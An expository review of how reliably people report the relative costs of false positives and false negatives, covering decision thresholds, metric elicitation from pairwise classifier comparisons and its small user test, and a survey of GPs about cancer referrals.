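# How reliably people report trade-offs between false positives and false negatives

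## False positives, false negatives and the cost ratio

A binary classifier is any procedure that sorts cases into two groups. Examples include a blood test that marks some patients as probably ill, a spam filter and, for some purposes, a jury. A classifier produces a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a case it shouldn't have, and a false negative, or miss, when it fails to flag a case it should have. Most classifiers have a setting that trades one error for the other. For example, a more sensitive blood test misses fewer sick patients but flags more healthy ones.

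Choosing a classifier's setting requires judging how bad one error is compared with the other. Data on the classifier cannot supply that judgement, so it has to come from people, usually doctors or other experts, sometimes patients or the public. How reliably people report it depends a good deal on what they are reporting, because several quantities go by names like "the trade-off" or "the acceptable number of false alarms".

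### Four outcomes and one threshold

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a woman awaiting surgery for an ovarian tumour. A statistical model called ADNEX estimates the probability that her tumour is malignant, and the surgeon must choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Advanced surgery is a true positive if the tumour is malignant and a false positive if it is benign. Conservative surgery is a true negative if the tumour is benign and a false negative if it is malignant. The confusion matrix shows how many patients have each of these four outcomes.

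The cost ratio is the harm of one false negative divided by the harm of one false positive. "Cost" here means any harm, not only money. Each harm is how much worse the outcome is than if the same patient had received the correct decision. Cancer harms a woman even when it is treated properly, so the harm of missing it includes only what proper treatment would have averted.

The threshold follows from this in a few lines. Let $p$ be the probability that the tumour is malignant, and let $U_{TP}$, $U_{FP}$, $U_{FN}$ and $U_{TN}$ be the values of the four outcomes. Advanced surgery has expected value $pU_{TP} + (1-p)U_{FP}$, and conservative surgery has $pU_{FN} + (1-p)U_{TN}$. The first is at least as large as the second when

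$$p\,(U_{TP}-U_{FN}) \;\ge\; (1-p)\,(U_{TN}-U_{FP}).$$

The bracket on the left is the cost of a miss, $C_{FN}$, and the bracket on the right is the cost of a false alarm, $C_{FP}$. Rearranging gives the rule: act when

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

With a cost ratio of $R$:1, the decision threshold is $1/(1+R)$. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the formula's use in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it in terms of the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one.

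A ratio of 1:1 gives a threshold of 50%, 10:1 gives 9.1%, and 20:1 gives 4.8%. The same formula converts a threshold back into a ratio. Van Calster and colleagues report that experts often recommend a 10% threshold for advanced ovarian surgery, which implies that a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. When thresholds are low, a small change in the threshold means a large change in the ratio, from 49:1 at 2% to 99:1 at 1%.

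Measuring each error as a difference from the correct decision for the same tumour changes the cost ratio. Suppose someone scores the four outcomes from 0 to 100: a benign tumour with conservative surgery gets 100, a benign tumour with needless advanced surgery 95, a malignant tumour properly treated 60, and a malignant tumour missed 15. The miss loses 45 points and the false alarm 5, so the cost ratio is 9:1 and the threshold 10%. If the same person, with the same values, measures both errors from perfect health instead, the miss loses 85 points, the ratio becomes 17:1, and the threshold falls to 5.6%. Michael DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, gives the technical reason to avoid the second method. Utility, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero, so ratios of differences are meaningful, unlike ratios of raw scores.

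Pi, Parisi and Luppi object in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2019) that subtracting the value of the correct verdict counts the same thing twice, because the cost of a false conviction already is the forgone benefit of a correct acquittal. The stated ratio can go straight into the formula if the speaker was already comparing each error with the correct verdict, but the objection fails if the speaker was comparing how bad the two errors are in themselves. A questionnaire has to make clear which comparison respondents should make.

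The standard measures of classifier performance imply a cost ratio even when a paper doesn't state one. Accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier gets right, treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that at two of the three, more than half of the papers evaluated classifiers by accuracy.

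### Cost ratio, average ratio, marginal ratio

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a hospital can choose between two classifiers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives) | 45 | 40 |
| Ill and missed (false negatives) | 5 | 10 |
| Well and flagged (false positives) | 190 | 95 |
| Well and left alone (true negatives) | 760 | 855 |
| Total cost if a miss is 10 times as bad | 240 | 195 |
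| Total cost if a miss is 20 times as bad | 290 | 295 |

Classifier A raises 190 false alarms and finds 45 cases. Its error ratio, which only compares counts of outcomes, is 4.2 false alarms per case found. Classifier B would have found 40 of those cases with only 95 false alarms. Choosing A over B finds five more cases but raises 95 more false alarms, a marginal ratio of 19 false alarms per extra case.

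A doctor says, "I accept ten false alarms per case." A meets that limit if the doctor means the average, which is 4.2, but not if the doctor means the number of false alarms for each additional case, which is 19. Comparing total costs shows which reading matches the cost ratio. At 10:1, A's five misses count for 50 and its false alarms for 190, a total of 240. B's total is 100 plus 95, or 195, so B is better. The two tie at 19:1, and A is slightly better at 20:1. The marginal ratio is therefore the one to compare with a person's cost ratio. The average doesn't affect the choice, although it is probably easier to picture.

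The marginal ratio also depends on how common the disease is. Moving from B to A raises both the share of sick patients found and the share of healthy patients flagged by ten percentage points. If only five in 1,000 patients were ill, the same change would produce 199 false alarms per extra case found. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second as the cutoff moves. According to *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), the best cutoff is where the curve's slope equals the ratio of false-positive to false-negative costs, each weighted by how common its group is. For the hospital, that slope is 19 divided by the cost ratio. The step from B to A has a slope of 1, which is below the 1.9 required at a cost ratio of 10:1 but just above the 0.95 required at 20:1.

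A and B score the same on the Youden index, a popular measure that adds the share of sick patients found to the share of healthy patients left alone. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising this index amounts to setting the threshold at the disease's prevalence. Here the prevalence is 5%, which implies a cost ratio of 19:1 that nobody at the hospital chose.

Questions used in practice can invite confusion between marginal and average trade-offs. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* recommends asking for the maximum number of patients a doctor would send for biopsy to find one cancer. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who answers ten, thinking of patients with similar health and similar views about the procedure. The doctor then applies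 this to each patient, choosing a biopsy if the risk is above 10% and careful monitoring otherwise. Used this way, the answer is marginal and corresponds to a cost ratio of 9:1, because nine of the ten biopsies find no cancer. A doctor who pictures a year's worth of patients at the clinic, including some obvious cases, will answer with an average.

A classifier's average number of false alarms per case found can be far lower than the number its threshold accepts. In a table from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, 69% of the patients flagged by a model with a 10% threshold had the condition. That is about 0.45 false alarms per case found, while the threshold accepts up to nine. The threshold's limit applies to patients who only just qualify, and most of those flagged have a much higher estimated risk. If the risk estimates are right, the average can never exceed that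 limit and is usually far below it. Someone who calls a good classifier's average "about what I would tolerate" may therefore be understating their cost ratio by a factor of twenty.

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by stating the margin in the question. A discrete choice experiment on bowel cancer screening, *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, estimated the largest fall in specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) that participants would accept in exchange for finding 10% more of the cancers.

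### Why an error ratio does not fix a threshold

DeKay argues that a desired ratio of errors does not by itself determine how certain jurors should be before they convict. Lawyers have long reasoned as if it did, starting from Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and concluding that jurors should convict at 91% certainty. According to DeKay, a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, including one in which false convictions are more common. The ratio also depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on what share of defendants are guilty.

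The same thing happens in medicine. Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 patients, of whom 125 are ill. Both consider a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, so they treat anyone whose risk is above 9.1%, and both have perfectly accurate risk estimates. The first clinic has a weak test that can only divide patients into 500 with a 5% risk and 500 with a 20% risk. It treats the second group, which gives 400 false alarms and 25 misses, or 16 false alarms for every miss. The second clinic's test picks out 50 patients with a 98% risk and leaves 950 at 8%. The clinic treats those 50, which gives one false alarm and 76 misses. Although the clinics share the same values and threshold, their ratios of false alarms to misses differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and only the first clinic has more false alarms than misses.

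The ratio of false alarms to misses also depends on the mix of patients. If the first clinic kept its weak test but saw 900 low-risk patients and 100 high-risk ones, it would have 80 false alarms and 45 misses, or fewer than two false alarms per miss.

Some critics have made the point with weaker examples. Pi and colleagues discuss a hypothetical set of trials from the law professor Lillquist, in which convicting at 70% certainty produces three false convictions and, by the rows of his table, 44 false acquittals (Pi and colleagues print 46). That ratio exceeds Blackstone's ten to one even though the threshold is far below 91%. Pi and colleagues object that the example assumes jurors whose certainty means very little, since four out of seven defendants whom jurors think 5% likely to be guilty are guilty. They concede that jurors' certainty might differ from the real frequency of guilt to a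 lesser degree. DeKay's argument doesn't depend on any such assumption, as the example of the clinics shows.

A probability threshold guarantees only upper limits on the expected shares of wrong decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that with a threshold of 90%, one should expect at most 10% of convictions and at most 90% of acquittals to be wrong. How far the actual shares fall below those limits depends on the cases that come to court. DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are sound and that the mistake is wanting a particular error ratio. Someone asked "How many false alarms per miss would you like to see?" should therefore give a different answer when the classifier or the population changes, even if their values stay the same.

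### Whether harms add up

All of this arithmetic is correct only if 190 false alarms are 190 times as bad as one. Most people who interpret a stated trade-off make the same kind of assumption without noticing. Someone who is indifferent between ten false alarms and one miss considers the ten false alarms together as bad as the miss. This means they consider a miss ten times as bad as one false alarm only if they also consider ten false alarms ten times as bad as one.

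That premise is often reasonable but sometimes plainly false. Classifier A flags 235 patients and B flags 135. If the hospital can offer 150 timely follow-up examinations, B's false alarms cause 95 people some worry and an extra appointment, while A's also delay examinations for sick patients. Each false alarm beyond the limit does more harm than the ones before it. Flores and colleagues make a related distinction between independent decisions, whose costs add, and decisions under a fixed quota, such as a set number of intensive care beds, where flagging one patient means passing over another.

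The usual performance metric for scoring and comparing classifiers is a weighted sum of the entries in the confusion matrix, which assumes that each additional error of a given type counts equally. A respondent who disagrees with this assumption may give answers that look erratic, implying one cost ratio for 100 patients and another for 10,000, when the fault lies in the formula. An interviewer can check for this by asking the same question about groups of two different sizes.

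### Stated and revealed preferences, and four tests

One of the two broad ways to learn a person's cost ratio is through a stated preference, which the person reports in answer to a question. The question may ask directly for the ratio, or for the risk at which they would want treatment. For example, *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not below it implicitly rates a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The question may also offer a choice between hypothetical options, such as classifiers A and B. This is still a stated preference because nobody receives the classifier they pick.

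Observers infer revealed preferences from people's actual decisions, such as which patients a doctor treats. To do this, they must make assumptions about what the doctor believed each patient's risk to be. Stated and revealed preferences can differ for reasons other than misreporting. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its calculated thresholds seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. The possible explanations they consider include that people do not maximise expected utility and that analysts have applied the formula to situations it does not fit.

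The least demanding test of whether a reported cost ratio is reliable is to ask the same person the same question some weeks later and see if the answer is about the same. Although failing this test is a serious problem, consistent answers prove little, because a doctor who takes "per case" to mean the average will probably do so again.

Different methods are less likely to agree by accident. Someone who says that a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive should also name a treatment threshold near 9% and prefer B to A. If the same person names 20% and prefers A, the three answers imply ratios of 10:1, 4:1 and more than 19:1, and an analyst who asked only one of the questions would miss the inconsistency.

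A reported ratio should also predict choices that weren't used to estimate it. At 10:1, a person should accept a more sensitive classifier if it adds eight false alarms for each extra case it detects, and reject it if it adds twelve. This test is informative only when the trade-offs are close to the reported ratio, because almost any ratio correctly predicts that people will accept one false alarm to detect an extra case.

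The last test is agreement with an outside standard, which only some problems have. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If the two events are equally harmful, treatment breaks even at a 10% risk of heart attack, or at 5% if the drug cuts the risk by a fifth. A doctor who accepts those premises but names a threshold of 30% is demonstrably mistaken. There is no such calculation for how a patient should weigh a painful biopsy against a small chance of a missed cancer.

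None of the four tests requires people to agree with one another. Van Calster and colleagues report that when clinicians from several countries discussed thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery, the thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, which means cost ratios from 19:1 down to 1.5:1. Some of that spread may be error, but some may reflect different patients, health systems or values. Telling these apart would require asking the same clinicians repeatedly.

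## Choosing between confusion matrices: metric elicitation and its first user test

Someone who cannot state a cost ratio may still be able to say which of two classifiers they prefer. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) built a procedure on this idea in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* and called it metric elicitation. A person chooses between two confusion matrices, and a computer uses the answer to select the next pair. After a few rounds, the computer reports the performance metric that fits the choices.

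They collect choices because, they say, people are often inaccurate when they rate things on an absolute scale. They cite a 2013 paper on active learning, a branch of machine learning, but present no evidence of their own that people are more accurate at comparing confusion matrices. They also assume that people already have a metric. The doctor in their running example has "innate reward values" for each kind of correct diagnosis, and the comparisons only reveal them.

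### Why the metric and the threshold are the same thing

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try the procedure on people. They write the metric as

$$\phi = a_0\,TN + (1-a_0)\,TP,$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the shares of all patients who are true positives and true negatives, and $a_0$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The errors are in there too. If a share $\pi$ of patients is ill, then $FN = \pi - TP$ and $FP = 1 - \pi - TN$, so the metric equals a constant minus $a_0\,FP + (1-a_0)\,FN$. A false positive costs $a_0$, a false negative costs $1-a_0$, and the cost ratio is $(1-a_0)/a_0$. A weight of 0.125 means 7:1.

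The same number is the person's decision threshold, because the threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two costs, and here the costs, $a_0$ and $1-a_0$, add up to 1. So a person with a weight of 0.125 should want a classifier that flags everyone whose risk is at least 12.5%. Finding the person's preferred threshold is therefore enough to learn the metric.

### The search, step by step

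The procedure needs a model that estimates each patient's risk. Each threshold on that risk gives a classifier with its own confusion matrix, from 0, which flags everyone, to 1, which flags practically no one. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that for anyone with a metric of this kind, the classifiers get steadily better as the threshold approaches the person's best threshold and steadily worse beyond it. One comparison can therefore rule out a range of thresholds, since someone who prefers a threshold of 25% to one of 50% cannot have a best threshold above 50%.

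Each round goes as follows:

1. The computer marks five thresholds in the current range: the two ends, the middle, and the two points halfway between the middle and the ends.
2. The person compares the confusion matrices of each neighbouring pair, which makes four comparisons.
3. The computer keeps half of the range. This is the lower half if the best of the five is the lower end or the point next to it, the middle half if the best is the middle, and otherwise the upper half.
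4. If the remaining range is still wider than a set tolerance, another round begins. If not, the computer reports the midpoint.

Suppose a person has a cost ratio of 7:1, so their best threshold is 12.5%. In round one they prefer 25% to 50%, and the computer keeps the range from 0 to 50%. In round two the five thresholds include 12.5%, which they prefer to both its neighbours, leaving 0 to 25%. In round three 12.5% is the middle threshold and they prefer it again, leaving 6.25% to 18.75%. Two more rounds narrow the range to between 10.9% and 14.1%, with a midpoint of 12.5%. The person has made 20 comparisons. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, a doctoral thesis, points out that three comparisons per round are enough, which would reduce the total to 15.

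Doubling the precision takes only one more round. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no other procedure can need fundamentally fewer questions.

### What the proofs assume about the person answering

These guarantees hold for people whose preferences depend only on the confusion matrix, who value correct decisions of both kinds, and whose metric has the right form. The 2019 paper covers weighted sums and ratios of weighted sums, such as the F-measure, a popular score that gives no credit for true negatives. Someone may fit neither form if their hospital can follow up only 150 patients and they therefore mind the two-hundredth false alarm more than the first, but the search will still give them a number.

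Hiranandani and colleagues allow for only one kind of mistake. They assume a person may answer wrongly when the two matrices differ in value by less than some small amount $\epsilon_\Omega$, and otherwise always answers correctly. Their proven bound on the error in the recovered weights grows with the square root of $\epsilon_\Omega$, which is much larger than $\epsilon_\Omega$ itself when $\epsilon_\Omega$ is small.

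The square root comes from the shape of the peak. If $f$ is the density of patients whose risk is close to the threshold, moving the threshold $\delta$ away from the best one lowers the metric by only about $\tfrac{1}{2} f \delta^2$. Suppose patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and compare thresholds of 12.5% and 25%, which are the best ones for cost ratios of 7:1 and 3:1. Per 100 patients, the higher threshold gives about 10.2 fewer false alarms and 2.3 more misses. To someone with a cost ratio of 7:1, the extra misses are as bad as 16.4 false alarms, so the higher threshold is worse by about six false alarms, which is less than the harm of a single miss. A person who cannot reliably detect a difference that small may end up with a cost ratio of 3:1 when their real one is 7:1. The comparisons get harder as the range narrows, which is also when accurate answers matter most.

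A slip in the first round does more damage. Suppose the person with a ratio of 7:1 turns down the classifier that flags everyone, but then mistakenly prefers the 50% threshold to the 25% one. The computer keeps the range from 25% to 75%, and no later answer can restore 12.5%. After five rounds, the highest cost ratio it can report is 2.8:1. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, in *Probabilistic Performance Metric Elicitation*, developed a version for noisier experts, in which each answer updates a probability distribution over the possible metrics without permanently ruling any out. Misunderstandings are a harder problem than random slips, because a person who misunderstands what a column means will do so in every round, and the search will settle on a precise but wrong metric.

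The 2019 experiments could not show whether real people meet these assumptions, because a formula supplied all the answers. On artificial data, the search recovered the formula's weights almost exactly. In the most lopsided weighted sum that Hiranandani and colleagues tried, one error counted as about 5.7 times as bad as the other. The later user test estimated a higher ratio for eight of its ten participants.

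### Extensions without people

Most later work has extended the method to more complex metrics. Hiranandani extends it to classifiers with more than two classes, and to metrics that penalise differences in error rates between social groups. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) allows squared terms, so that a large gap between groups can count for more than twice as much as a gap half its size. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds costs and rewards that a confusion matrix leaves out, such as running costs and speed.

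The newest related method covers classifiers that may name several classes when they are uncertain. In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) try to measure how much vagueness a user will accept in exchange for fewer errors. In one example, the user chooses between a classifier that gives the single right answer in 80% of cases and a more cautious one that does so in 65% and, in another 20%, names two classes, one of which is right. The choice halves the range of possible values for a parameter that represents the user's tolerance of vagueness.

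None of these researchers tested their extension on people. They checked that the procedure converged on a target they had chosen themselves, which is a reasonable check of an algorithm. But the number of comparisons a respondent would have to make grows quickly. Bhateja and colleagues needed 200 for three classes and three extra costs or rewards.

### Whether people can read a confusion matrix

People have to understand confusion matrices before they can choose between them. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, studied this understanding with an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They surveyed 102 online workers, and 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive". One asked whether a true positive was a "positive positive". The survey also found that 54% were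 confused about which direction to read the table in.

Shen and colleagues then ran an experiment with 483 people who had never come across a confusion matrix. Each person saw one of five displays and answered 11 factual questions about it. With the standard table, people got 6.65 right on average. Replacing the technical terms with plain descriptions, such as "labelled high risk but did not reoffend", raised the average to 8.18. A flow chart with the same plain labels added another 0.73. Bar charts and tree diagrams made no clear difference to the total score.

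The four questions that only required finding a count are the most relevant to metric elicitation. People answered 69% of these correctly with the standard table and 90% with plain labels. They did much worse on the three questions that required working out a probability, such as how likely a new defendant who would not reoffend was to get a high-risk label. They answered 42% of these correctly with the standard table and about 70% with the flow chart.

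People gave better answers with the flow chart, but they did not find it easier to understand. An interviewer who asks "Is this clear?" will therefore learn little about whether the respondent has read the numbers correctly. A few factual questions would be a better check.

### Ten people and a breast cancer classifier

Ali and colleagues put the whole procedure on a web page and tried it on ten people aged 25 to 28. Four were in graduate school, three had master's degrees and three had doctorates. Five knew nothing about machine learning, and none called themselves advanced. Five had no knowledge of healthcare, two had some and three did not answer. Each session was a video call in which the subject shared their screen.

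Ali and colleagues used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which describes 699 tumour samples by nine features. About 35% of the samples are malignant. They used half of the data to fit a logistic regression, a standard model for estimating probabilities, and the other half to compute the confusion matrix for each of 10,001 thresholds. With only about 350 test samples, neighbouring thresholds often give identical matrices. According to the fuller account in Hiranandani's thesis, the researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve to these results and took the matrices for the search from it.

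The page showed each matrix as a flow chart beside a bar chart, with numbers out of 100 patients. After practice questions on reading the charts, the subject saw two "computer systems" side by side and chose the one they would prefer their doctor to use. This wording puts the subject in the patient's position, although the method's motivating example is about a doctor's judgement. The search stopped once the range was narrower than 0.05. The page then showed fifteen random pairs without announcing the change, and Ali and colleagues used these to measure how often the elicited metric agreed with the subject's choice.

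The table converts their results into cost ratios. The third column gives the ratios at the two ends of the final range. The last column shows how well a very simple rule would have scored, using a calculation explained below.

| Subjects | Weight on true negatives | Cost ratio | Final range | Agreement on 15 pairs | Expected agreement of "always more true positives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 31:1 | 20:1 to 63:1 | 87%, 100% | 99% |
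| 3 | 0.125 | 7:1 | 6.1:1 to 8.1:1 | 87%, 93%, 93% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.141 | 6.1:1 | 5.4:1 to 7:1 | 87%, 100%, 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 2.0:1 | 1.9:1 to 2.2:1 | 73% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.359 | 1.8:1 | 1.7:1 to 1.9:1 | 87% | 84% |

All ten subjects gave more weight to misses than to false alarms. Agreement scores ranged from 73% to 100%, with nine of the ten above 85%. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that the approach works, but add that nobody can tell how well it works without a baseline.

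Five halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 leave a range 1/32 wide, or about 0.031. That is precise enough in the middle of the scale but not at the low end. For the two subjects at 0.031, the range runs from 0.016 to 0.047, so even if they answered every question perfectly, their cost ratio could be anything from 20:1 to 63:1. Many medical tests for serious diseases have thresholds in this region. A search that halved the range of cost ratios on a logarithmic scale would spread its precision more evenly.

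### What the subjects said afterwards

In interviews after the task, Ali and colleagues asked which error was worse. All ten subjects said it was worse to label a patient with cancer as low risk. The interviewers then asked how much worse, giving "10x worse for me" as an example answer, and none of the ten could answer with full confidence. The subjects agreed that comparing two matrices was easier.

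Hiranandani treats this as evidence that metric elicitation is needed, arguing that people have a trade-off in mind but cannot express it. But people can find a question easier without answering it more accurately. The finding fits just as well with the possibility that the subjects had no settled ratio, because a search that always ends in a number would have given them one anyway. Running the search again a few weeks later would help to distinguish these explanations, since a ratio that people really hold should come out roughly the same. Nobody did this, and the researchers didn't report the subjects' rough guesses, which they could have compared with the elicited ratios.

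The researchers drew up guidelines from the interviews and their own observations, five in the paper and nine in the thesis. Several aim to reduce clutter. After a few rounds the subjects looked only at the flow charts, and some looked only at the misses and false alarms within them, so a future version might show nothing else. Some subjects who knew machine learning took "labelled high risk" to mean the true diagnosis, and Hiranandani suggests "predicted" instead. The guidelines also recommend timing the answers, showing numbers out of more than 100 patients, and asking people for an intuitive guess at the cost ratio, which could also serve as the missing baseline.

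Another guideline is to describe the consequences of the errors. One subject wanted to know about the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm and the side effects of drugs, and others asked about the stage of the cancer. Subjects read that some patients without cancer were "labelled high risk", but a false alarm that leads to a second scan is far less harmful than one that leads to an operation. Two subjects with the same values could have given very different answers because they imagined different consequences.

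The guidelines also recommend showing rates, such as the percentage of cancer patients whom the system finds, alongside the counts. Some subjects asked for this, but it creates a new ambiguity. With 35 cancer patients and 65 healthy ones in every 100, one percentage point is 0.35 people in the first group and 0.65 in the second. Someone who would accept a seven-point drop in the percentage of healthy patients correctly cleared for a one-point rise in the percentage of cancers found has a cost ratio of 13:1, while someone who would accept seven fewer healthy patients cleared for one more cancer found has a ratio of 7:1. An analyst would have to know whether the person was looking at rates or counts.

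### What the agreement score cannot distinguish

Whether an agreement of 87% or 100% shows that the metric captured how each subject weighs the two errors depends on the fifteen pairs used to measure it. Hiranandani reports that these pairs came from a circle of radius 0.1 around the point where $TP$ is 0.175 and $TN$ is 0.325. Since 35% of patients have cancer, tossing a coin for each patient would produce this point, finding half of the cancers and raising false alarms for half of the healthy patients. The evaluation therefore used much worse classifiers than the search did, where they lay on the curve of the best available trade-offs.

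Each classifier can be plotted as a point, with true positives on the horizontal axis and true negatives on the vertical. A linear metric is a direction on this plot, and the person prefers whichever classifier lies further along it. When two points are drawn at random from a circle, the line between them is equally likely to have any orientation. So in about half of the pairs, one classifier has both more true positives and more true negatives. These pairs involve no trade-off, and every sensible metric scores that classifier higher.

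A person who ignores false alarms and always picks the classifier with more true positives would agree with a 7:1 metric on about 95% of pairs, and would have an even chance of agreeing with it on all fifteen. The metric points in the direction (0.875, 0.125) and the person's rule points along the horizontal axis, so the angle between them is $\arctan(1/7)$, or 8.1 degrees. They disagree only when the line between the two classifiers falls within a wedge of 8.1 degrees out of a possible 180, which happens 4.5% of the time.

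The last column of the table repeats this calculation for every elicited metric. Averaged over the ten metrics, a person who always picked the confusion matrix with more true positives would be expected to agree with the metric 94% of the time. The subjects agreed with their own metrics 91% of the time, so a high score is not evidence that a subject traded one error against the other. Even a person who considers the two errors equally bad would agree with a 7:1 metric on about 80% of the pairs, or twelve out of fifteen.

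The scores do rule out random clicking, which would average 50%, and subjects who mind false alarms far more than misses. The interviews had already established that much. To tell a subject's ratio of 7:1 from 3:1 or 20:1, the researchers would have needed some pairs in which the more sensitive classifier adds, say, five false alarms for each extra cancer found, and others in which it adds ten.

### Rounding and the most common answer

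The search might provide better evidence, because it used classifiers that really do trade one error for the other. Someone who always chose fewer misses should have ended at the bottom of the scale, with a weight of 0.016 and a cost ratio of 63:1, but no subject did. One subject explained that they tried to minimise misses, but "not when very large number of false positives were there". This describes a real trade-off, although most subjects said only that they preferred the system with fewer misses.

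The page showed numbers out of 100, so two classifiers with slightly different miss rates could appear to have the same number of misses. Hiranandani notes that this made some comparisons trivial. When the misses look equal, everyone picks the classifier with fewer false alarms, and the program counts that choice as evidence that the person wants a higher threshold.

A worked example shows how much this could matter. The smooth curve in the thesis assumes that patients lie evenly along a scale on which risk follows a logistic curve. Except at the extremes, the numbers of errors per 100 patients at a threshold $\tau$ are then

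$$\text{misses} = k\ln\frac{1}{1-\tau}, \qquad \text{false alarms} = k\ln\frac{1}{\tau},$$

where $k$ is smaller for a more accurate model. Suppose that the model makes two errors of each kind at a threshold of 50%, so that $k$ is about 2.9. At every threshold below 16%, the number of misses then rounds to zero. Imagine a subject who always picks the system with fewer misses and considers false alarms only when the misses are equal. Such a person has no cost ratio, since no number of false alarms would outweigh one visible miss. Yet if they go through the five rounds with rounded numbers, the search ends at a weight of 0.141 or 0.156, depending on how they answer one pair that looks identical on the screen. The computer would report a cost ratio of 6.1:1 or 5.4:1.

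Six of the ten subjects ended at 0.125 or 0.141. They may share a cost ratio of between six and seven to one, or they may have followed the simple rule until the misses rounded to zero. The true value of $k$ could differ from the one in the example, which would raise or lower the result, but we can't tell from the published results which explanation is right. Showing numbers out of 10,000, as Hiranandani recommends, would remove most of the problem.

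### Later tests with people

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, ran a much larger study without using the search. They asked 837 crowd workers in the United States to each choose twenty times between two hypothetical job-matching models. Every question listed ten applicants with their race, level of expertise and whether they had been hired, along with the two models' predictions. They used a discrete choice model to estimate how much weight each worker gave to four performance measures and three fairness measures, and then sorted the workers into five clusters.

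Their design can show which error a worker considers worse, and how consistently, but not how much worse. In every question the two models disagreed about just two of the ten applicants, and both were right about the other eight. A worker could therefore face a choice between one false negative and one false positive, but never between one false negative and several false positives. Someone with a cost ratio of 2:1 and someone with a ratio of 20:1 should make the same choice every time.

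As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a second test of the search on people. The evidence that people can report a cost ratio by choosing between confusion matrices still comes from ten young graduates who imagined themselves as patients, none of whom reported working in healthcare.

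## Family doctors asked how many false alarms one cancer is worth

In England, a general practitioner (GP) who suspects cancer can urgently refer the patient for a specialist appointment or tests within two weeks. Most of these referrals find no cancer. Unlike the ten graduates who tried metric elicitation, GPs weigh missed cancers against needless referrals as part of their job, so one might expect them to report the trade-off well.

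In *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) asked 200 GPs about false positives and false negatives, and compared their answers with decisions the GPs had just made.

### Nine patients and two questions

The GPs, seven of them trainees, worked through nine online vignettes of patients with possible bowel cancer. One described a 57-year-old man whose bowel habits had changed in the last few weeks. Another described a 75-year-old woman with abdominal pain, weight loss, blood in her stool and a brother with bowel cancer. QCancer, a public risk calculator, estimated his risk at 0.69% and hers at 40.14%.

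For each patient, the GPs said how likely they were to refer, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", which the researchers scored from −2 to +2. They also rated the patient's risk as negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw QCancer's estimate and could change both answers. They kept their referral answer 75% of the time. When they changed it, they became less likely to refer 268 times and more likely 176 times.

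After the last patient, the GPs answered general questions about their values, including two about errors.

| | Severity ratings | Acceptable false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| What the GPs rated or stated | How bad it is to refer "a patient who should not have been referred", and how bad it is not to refer one who should have been | How many urgent referrals of patients who turn out not to have cancer are acceptable for one cancer diagnosis |
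| Scale | 0 to 100 for each error | 0 to 100 |
| Score | Rating for a miss minus rating for a false alarm | The number itself |
| Median | 65 | 33 |
| Mean | 61.5 | 43.2 |
| Standard deviation | 24.4 | 29.7 |
| Unusual answers | Six GPs did not rate a miss as worse | 34 GPs (17%) answered 90 or more |

Only the acceptable number of false alarms can be converted into a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. A difference of 65 between the two severity ratings could come from a GP who rated a miss 100 and a false alarm 35, a ratio of less than 3:1, or from one who rated them 66 and 1, a ratio of 66:1.

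### Which answer predicted referrals

The two answers had a correlation of 0.26, so either one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. Kostopoulou and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this correlation and for one of 0.092 between the acceptable number and the GPs' attitudes to uncertainty. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.092 has a p-value of about 0.2, so the researchers probably counted each GP once per vignette. This wouldn't change the size of the correlations, and 0.26 would still be significant if each GP were counted once.

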